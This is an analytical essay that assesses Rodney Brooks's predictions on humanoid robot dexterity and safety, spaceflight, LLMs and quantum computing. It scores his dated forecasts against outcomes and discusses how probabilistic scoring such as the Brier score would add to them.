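Companies such as Figure and Tesla want humanoids to take over manual jobs without changing the workplace, so the robots need hands about as capable as ours. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argued that the companies' training methods would not give robots that dexterity. Both companies had turned to video of people doing chores. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras. The companies hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labeling and LLMs, in which networks learned from huge amounts of data what engineers had failed to program by hand.

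Brooks objects that in all three cases engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems divide sound into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image systems keep neighboring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, an arrangement modeled on animal vision. LLMs receive text as tokens, which are words or common fragments of words, and turn each into a long list of numbers. All this builds on older technology for storing and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, and people have no such technology for touch.

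To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Their training produces a policy, which maps current sensor readings to immediate actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

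The video is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did light the match, and she had no practice at working without feeling. A reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks gave a good reply, that her dexterity is far from what factories and nursing require, and that without touch nobody could reach into a bag and pick out an unseen object. He has less of an answer to another reader, who recalled that skeptics once said machines could not master language from text alone, without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks says in the essay that LLMs did master language from text alone, and that this surprised him.

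When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful because they work around the clock, Brooks replied that speed was not his point and that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period."

Brooks had cited some of these tasks himself. Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust AI, had proposed a humanoid "Olympics" of 15 household chores and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose software for robots, completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots had simple pincers and no force sensing, yet they used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. In *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson admits he was "wrong on all those counts" in expecting some tasks to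 need force feedback and others many-fingered hands.

The robots learned from demonstrations by people operating them remotely. Physical Intelligence started with a model it had already trained on many other robot tasks, and most of the new tasks needed less than nine hours of extra data. A comparison model without that earlier robot training completed none of them. Holson explains the missing touch by saying that a camera on the wrist can show forces indirectly, because the rubber on the fingers bends and the bread gives way under the knife.

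The average success rate was only 52 percent, and Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. Its pincers could not peel an orange without a tool and were too wide for a shirt sleeve. So Brooks can still say that nobody has built a human-like hand that works in general. But several chores that seemed to need touch turned out not to, and Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

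Figure's results bear more directly on the claim about wrong data. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials in the 30 homes, against 9 percent for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure had decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, which is the kind of data Brooks dismissed. The data may well be incomplete, but it is not the wrong data, since it raised the success rate sixfold. The tasks were fairly forgiving, though. Folding towels, for example, doesn't take much force or fine finger control, as Holson had pointed out before Brooks wrote his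 essay.

Some robots now do paid work of this kind. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Robots are finally folding towels* that a robot from the French startup Gobano folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5 percent success rate. It worked at 68 percent of a person's pace, so it did about 12 hours of human work in that time. A robot from Ultra, using software from Physical Intelligence, packed real customer orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy.

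Both jobs fit Brooks's view of hardware better than his view of learning. In January 2026 he predicted large markets for special-purpose manipulators, including ones for clothing, and doubted that the human hand was the best design for most work. The developers argue that many kinds of robot can share one general model. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced that other companies could adapt its latest models by uploading their own data. If this works, robots will have specialized bodies, as Brooks expects, but run on general-purpose software.

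Progress has also sped up since the summer. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, then improved sharply. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Three months of data is too little to project very far ahead, but Brooks's remark in January that learning had "failed to accelerate performance" in articulated hands already needs to be reexamined.

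### The danger of falling

Brooks's argument about safety has held up better. Today's walking humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that quickly put a lot of energy into their legs. If a robot falls anyway, its legs can swing and hit someone hard. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size robot while it walks.

The danger from a humanoid robot grows faster than its height, so a larger version of a small robot that feels safe may not be safe. Doubling a robot's dimensions multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by eight, and Brooks says the energy also rises eightfold. That understates the energy released by a simple fall, which rises about 16 times because the larger robot also has twice as far to fall. Makers can use lighter robots, but Brooks points out that these cannot carry much or support an elderly person.

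Holson agrees about the risk and prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base. He also suggests people might accept dangerous humanoids if they were valuable enough, as they accept cars. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of the two-legged robot Digit, wrote under Brooks's essay that a robot safe enough to work beside people in industry was 24 months away, which would be about the autumn of 2027, and called this estimate conservative. Brooks was unimpressed. He had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, and had not gone near a walking one since.

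### Three forecasts for 2036

In 2025 Brooks predicted that deployable dexterity would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids would stay too unsafe for close contact without new types of mechanical systems. The safety prediction is clear enough to score, and nothing in 2026 has overturned it. "Pathetic" is much vaguer, and in January 2026 he added that dexterity might improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. His essay on humanoids predicts more precisely that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. At the current pace, that prediction could fail well before 2036.

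Brooks predicts that academics will develop promising alternatives to the artificial neurons now in use, but that no clear winner will emerge by 2036. Today's neurons multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and squash the total into a fixed range. He expects the cost of training and running huge networks of them to push researchers to look for something better. The leading models of late 2026 still use neurons of this general kind. Brooks has promised to summarize the alternatives in his January 2027 post, which should make the forecast easier to judge. For now, a few interesting laboratory projects would be enough to satisfy it.

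Brooks predicted that the ability to explain which data led to which outputs would be key to good deployments of LLMs, and that companies would compete over mechanisms to keep the models "boxed in." He cited the source links in Google Gemini's answers as early support. But a link to a web page does not show which training data produced an answer, and LLMs have spread widely without a way to show this. His prediction about boxing in looks better, because companies do surround their models with checks and restrictions. Brooks also said that more training does not necessarily improve LLMs, whereas boxing them in does. He probably underrates what better training can still do, since the jump in robot control came with new and more capable models.

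## The whole list as a test of a forecaster, with spaceflight as the example

By July 2026 Brooks had settled 34 of the 53 date labels on his 2018 list, and 29 of those were right. This count accepts his rulings except on Waymo's San Francisco taxis, which arrived about eight years before he said they could. Much of his high score, 85 percent, comes from the kinds of prediction he chose to make.

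### Counting the labels

Brooks's *My Dated Predictions* (2018) contains these labels:

| 2018 table | NET | BY | NIML | Year only | Total | Settled by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 10 |
| Robotics and AI | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 13 |
| Space | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| All | 36 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 53 | 34 |

Someone who answered "never" to every item in January 2018 would have passed the same 22 settled NET labels as Brooks and failed the same two. They would also have been right about the hyperloop and, if one accepts Brooks's harsh verdict on his own forecast, right that no satisfactory conversational agent would arrive in 2025. Of the eight settled BY labels, they would have got two right, while Brooks got six. In total, Brooks got 29 items right, and someone who always answered "never" would have got 26.

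Even that lead is slightly overstated, because the first item Brooks labeled BY wasn't a forecast. He predicted academic rumblings about the limits of deep learning by 2017, but he posted this on January 1, 2018, with the comment that it was already happening.

The NET labels were still useful, because many executives were promising the same things much sooner. They show that Brooks was right to doubt those promises, but not that he could tell when the events would happen. A NET label is safer the earlier its date is, so he gets no credit in his marks for setting a date close to the event. The list also consists largely of claims he considered overblown, so "not yet" was the right answer to most of it.

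Brooks saw part of this problem himself. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that two ideas wouldn't happen for a while, when no company was pursuing either of them. The ideas were freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves. He changed the color of the freeway-lane prediction to mark it as too optimistic, although it was technically correct. He should have done this more often. By 2026 his key no longer listed a separate color for NET ("no earlier than") dates that had passed long before the event.

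### What happened in space

Half of the settled BY labels are in the space table. They are a better test than the four on AI because anyone can look up a launch date, while the AI labels mostly concern what people were saying.

| What Brooks predicted | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A private company next launches people on a suborbital flight | BY 2018 | Virgin Galactic did so on December 13, 2018 |
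| People next reach orbit on a US booster | NET 2019, BY 2021 | SpaceX launched two astronauts on May 30, 2020 |
| Two different companies have done this | BY 2022 | Boeing followed in June 2024 |
| A few handfuls of people pay for suborbital flights | NET 2020 | About 20 had paid by the end of 2022 |
| Suborbital flights more often than weekly | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Blue Origin flew seven times in 2025, then paused |
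| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | One or two a year from 2022 to 2025 |
| Cargo lands on Mars for people to use later | NET 2026 | Nobody has sent any |
| People on Mars use that cargo | NET 2032 | Open |
| First "permanent" colony on Mars | NET 2036 | Open |

The forecast about the next crewed US launch is the most impressive one here. SpaceX and Boeing both had crewed flights scheduled for 2018. Brooks gave a three-year window that began after 2018, and SpaceX flew in the middle of it. Someone who only doubted the schedule would have got the start of the window right, but not the end.

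Brooks had less margin on the first suborbital flight, which Virgin Galactic made 18 days before his deadline. His loose wording may also have helped him, because it set no minimum altitude. On its 2021 flights, the same craft reached a little under 90 kilometers, short of the 100 kilometers that many people treat as the edge of space. The 2018 flight met the forecast as written, so the mark is fair.

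Boeing's capsule, Starliner, was about a year and a half late for his BY 2022 label. Brooks is harder on himself and calls it three years. He adds that everyone had assumed the companies would be able to bring their astronauts back. Starliner could not be trusted to do so, and its two passengers came home in a SpaceX capsule after nine extra months on the International Space Station. The 2018 prediction was only about launching people, so Brooks is adding a condition he hadn't stated. The same habit makes his Waymo ruling so contentious, though here he had already marked himself wrong.

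Brooks's forecast of weekly suborbital flights by 2026 failed badly. Only Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin have flown tourists on such trips. Virgin Galactic stopped in June 2024 to build new vehicles and planned only test flights for late 2026. Blue Origin paused its flights for two years at the end of January 2026 to concentrate on landing people on the Moon, so neither company could make the forecast come true by the end of 2026.

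The orbital forecast depends on the word "regular." Axiom arranged one paid trip to the space station each year from 2022 to 2025, which many people would call regular. When Brooks marked the forecast correct in July 2026, he wrote about "tourist" flights and pointed out that most of Axiom's passengers were astronauts from government agencies. But his original wording was "paying customer," which includes governments. His 2018 comment on the prediction does support a stricter reading of "regular," because in it he cites Russia's earlier business as falling short. Russia had sold eight seats between 2001 and 2009, or roughly one a year. By that standard Axiom falls short too, so the mark should stand.

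The Mars forecasts show how little a correct NET label can mean. SpaceX said it would land cargo by 2022. Brooks added four years because he thought the company might do it by then to make a statement. His label is correct, but he now says the landing is many years away and that he was taken in by the hype. He also doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 and expects no settlement before 2050. He will probably still get to color NET 2032 and NET 2036 green, and in July he said he expected to check them off as "not wrong."

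### What the list left out

Brooks's biggest surprise in space was the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, a success that none of his predictions covered. The rocket had flown 46 times in the eight years before he posted his list. Eight years later the total was 582, and SpaceX was launching more than three a week. Brooks calls this sustained growth of 38 percent a year, but that is roughly the growth rate of the total, not of launches per year. About half of the flights carried SpaceX's own cargo, mostly Starlink internet satellites.

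This was a missed opportunity, because in 2018 Brooks had correctly put reusable rockets among the easier technologies, reasoning that engineers could build on decades of earlier work. But he wrote several of his space predictions in response to announcements by Elon Musk, and Musk's boldest announcements were about Mars and the Moon. A list designed to test Brooks's judgment, rather than Musk's, would have included some things that Brooks expected to happen quickly.

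His yearly posts also contain many forecasts that are not in the tables and so don't count toward his record. In January 2026 he was sure that NASA would not land astronauts on the Moon in 2027 with SpaceX's Starship, because the plan needed so many refueling flights. That looks right, since by July NASA wanted to use the 2027 mission to practice docking in Earth orbit. In the same post he thought Blue Origin would probably fly more tourists in 2026, and praised it for coming close to keeping its promises. The company paused the flights before the end of January.

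In January 2026 Brooks presented his decision to leave Bitcoin's price out of the 2018 list as a lesson in keeping to subjects he understands. But in January 2023 he had predicted that all existing cryptocurrencies would "fade away and lose their remaining value" (Brooks, 2023). Over the next three years Bitcoin rose to several times its January 2023 price. He gave no date for the prediction, so it can't strictly fail yet, and he left it out of his 2026 account.

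### What probabilities would add

A BY label doesn't show how sure Brooks was. He wrote "I hope!" next to BY 2040 for dexterous robot hands, so he was evidently more confident in some labels than in others.

The Brier score is a common way to mark forecasts that come with probabilities. For each forecast, take the stated probability and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. Square the result, then average over all the forecasts:

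Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Here is the calculation for the four BY labels on space. The first set of errors is based on reading each label as a claim of certainty, and the second is based on probabilities invented for this example.

| Event | In time? | Error if Brooks was certain | Invented probability | Error with that probability |
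|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private suborbital flight by 2018 | Yes | 0 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Crew on a US booster by 2021 | Yes | 0 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Second company by 2022 | No | 1 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Weekly suborbital flights by 2026 | No | 1 | 30% | 0.09 |
| **Average** | | **0.50** | | **0.14** |

If the labels meant certainty, Brooks would score 0.50, the same as someone who gave all four events no chance and worse than someone who gave each a 50 percent chance. That is unfair to Brooks, who was surely not certain. The invented forecaster does much better by giving higher probabilities, on average, to the two events that happened. Brooks may well have had a similar sense of which forecasts were less certain, but he can't get credit for it because he didn't write it down.

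Four events are far too few to measure anyone's skill. If all 53 labels had probabilities, though, readers could check whether the things he called 90 percent likely happened about 90 percent of the time. The NET labels would also be more informative, because they would show whether he was 95 percent or only 60 percent sure that something wouldn't happen before 2028.

Yearly probabilities would also record his changes of mind, good or bad, which do not affect his current score. In January 2024 he thought weekly suborbital flights by 2026 were doubtful, and a year later he thought they looked impossible. In January 2026, just before Blue Origin's pause, he still saw a small chance for that year and thought 2028 was starting to look plausible. His views on electric cars changed even more. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, thought they might reach 30 percent of US sales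 in 2026, which would have made his NET 2027 label too pessimistic. Two years later he said they could not possibly reach it even in 2027.

### Brooks as his own judge

Brooks deserves credit for leaving the original post online and returning to it for eight years, when most pundits would have let people forget their predictions. He also admits errors. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) conceded that he had been too pessimistic about when venture capitalists would stop being impressed by the words "deep learning." He said he had written that prediction out of frustration, and called it stupid.

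In the same post, he refused to let other forecasters blame Covid for their missed dates. He argued that forecasts tend to be too early because people underestimate how often something unexpected will get in the way, and the pandemic was one such event. He applied the same rule to himself in 2026, when he marked his forecast of weekly flights as too optimistic even though Blue Origin's change of plan was outside his control.

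Brooks is lenient with himself about what counts as an error. He has plainly admitted being too pessimistic only on the venture-capital label, and he had said in 2018 that nobody would be able to tell exactly when investors changed their minds. That was a minor concession. Admitting an error on the Waymo taxis would be a much bigger one, and there he introduced a new category instead. He probably believes his reasons, but a forecaster who also sets the definitions will tend to find the reading that suits him.

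Brooks adds to this problem by judging some predictions before their dates. His change of mind on electric cars shows how quickly a well-informed view can shift. He settled the hyperloop prediction 26 years early, when he could have written that he expected it to hold.

One reader of the 2025 Scorecard, in the discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, said that anyone who wants a credible record should keep it on an outside platform such as Metaculus. People on Metaculus give probabilities for questions with written rules, and staff decide the outcomes. This would resolve most of the objections to Brooks's marking, but it wouldn't address his choice of questions, and people could still argue about badly written rules. A probability also leaves out the reasoning, which is often the best part of Brooks's posts.

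Outside judges can change a forecaster's score considerably, as they did for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers later recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged only about half of his predictions for that year to be true. His predictions for 2019 did worse, with the volunteers judging more than half to be false. Brooks's forecasts are usually more specific than Kurzweil's, so outside judges would probably change fewer of his marks, but the taxi row shows that they would change some.

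Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another prominent critic of AI hype, also grades himself. He publishes predictions for the coming year and reviews them when it ends. This gives readers results quickly and lets him drop stale questions. But one-year predictions are easy for a skeptic, because most large changes take longer. Brooks's 32-year horizon is a much harder test, at least for the few labels that commit him to something happening.

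### Mistakes in the record

The date for the first driverless taxi service in Brooks's tables changed from NET 2022 to NET 2021, although he wrote in January 2026 that he had not changed any text in the first three columns since 2018. The tables of January 2020 and January 2021 still have the original date. The wrong date first appears in the January 2022 table, where Brooks says he has only added comments, and it remains in later versions.

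The wrong year was almost certainly an accident. Brooks first marked the prediction as correct in January 2022, the right time to settle a NET 2022 label. If he had believed the date was 2021, he could have settled it a year earlier. He probably mistyped the year while coloring the cell, or copied it from the freeway-lane prediction, which was NET 2021.

The change doesn't affect his mark. An earlier date makes a NET label easier to pass, but no service he was willing to count existed before 2022, so he passes with either date. Anyone who counts Waymo's 2019 service in the Phoenix suburbs would fail him with either date.

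Brooks makes other slips of this kind. In the text of the 2022 post he says he predicted a few handfuls of paying suborbital customers no earlier than 2022, but his table correctly gives 2020. In July 2026 he introduced his two early calls on space by saying that unexpected events guaranteed he had been correct, then conceded a few paragraphs later that he had been wrong about one of them. These mistakes are harmless, and readers can find them only because he keeps the old posts online.

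### The ten-year predictions

The five forecasts Brooks added in 2025 avoid the main weakness of the NET labels because each describes what will be true at the end of a decade, but most have no clear test.

Brooks predicts, for example, that the successful quantum computers will be analog rather than digital, and that their impact will be on materials and physics. A digital quantum computer performs a series of separate steps on quantum bits, much as an ordinary computer does on ordinary bits. An analog one is set up so that its own physics imitates the system someone wants to study, such as a new material.

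Brooks's doubts about digital machines begin with Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method for finding the prime factors of large numbers. A computer that could run it at scale could break much of the encryption used on the internet. But the algorithm assumes that the quantum bits make no errors, and today's machines make many. Existing methods for correcting the errors slow the computation down, and he doubts that anyone will invent better ones, test them and put them into production within ten years.

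To show how slow progress has been, Brooks wrote that an IBM group factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001, and that by late 2024 the record was 35 bits, which allows numbers up to about 34 billion. He said that at that rate it could take another 500 years to reach the 1,024-bit numbers used in the weakest encryption he considers. But based on his figures, a gain of 31 bits in 23 years, the remaining 989 bits would take about 730 years.

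The 35-bit figure also seems to be wrong. A reader pointed out that the paper Brooks cites refers to numbers up to 35, which need only six bits. This fits the published demonstrations of Shor's algorithm, which have factored numbers such as 15 and 21. The correction makes progress look even slower than Brooks thought, but the same reader argued that the size of the largest factored number is the wrong measure for now, because it will hardly change until error correction works well and may then grow quickly. If so, neither the 500-year nor the 730-year figure is much help in forecasting 2036.

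This forecast is also further from Brooks's own field than the other four, and it appears in the same post as his remark about sticking to what he knows. His general view may still be right, but he doesn't say what would make a machine "successful," and he complains that people in the field are "a little squirrelly" about whether their computers are digital or analog. He could have given a probability that no digital quantum computer will factor a 1,024-bit number before 2036. If a digital machine helped chemists develop a better battery, it would fit his forecast about the impact but contradict his forecast about the machine's design, and Brooks would have to decide which half mattered more.
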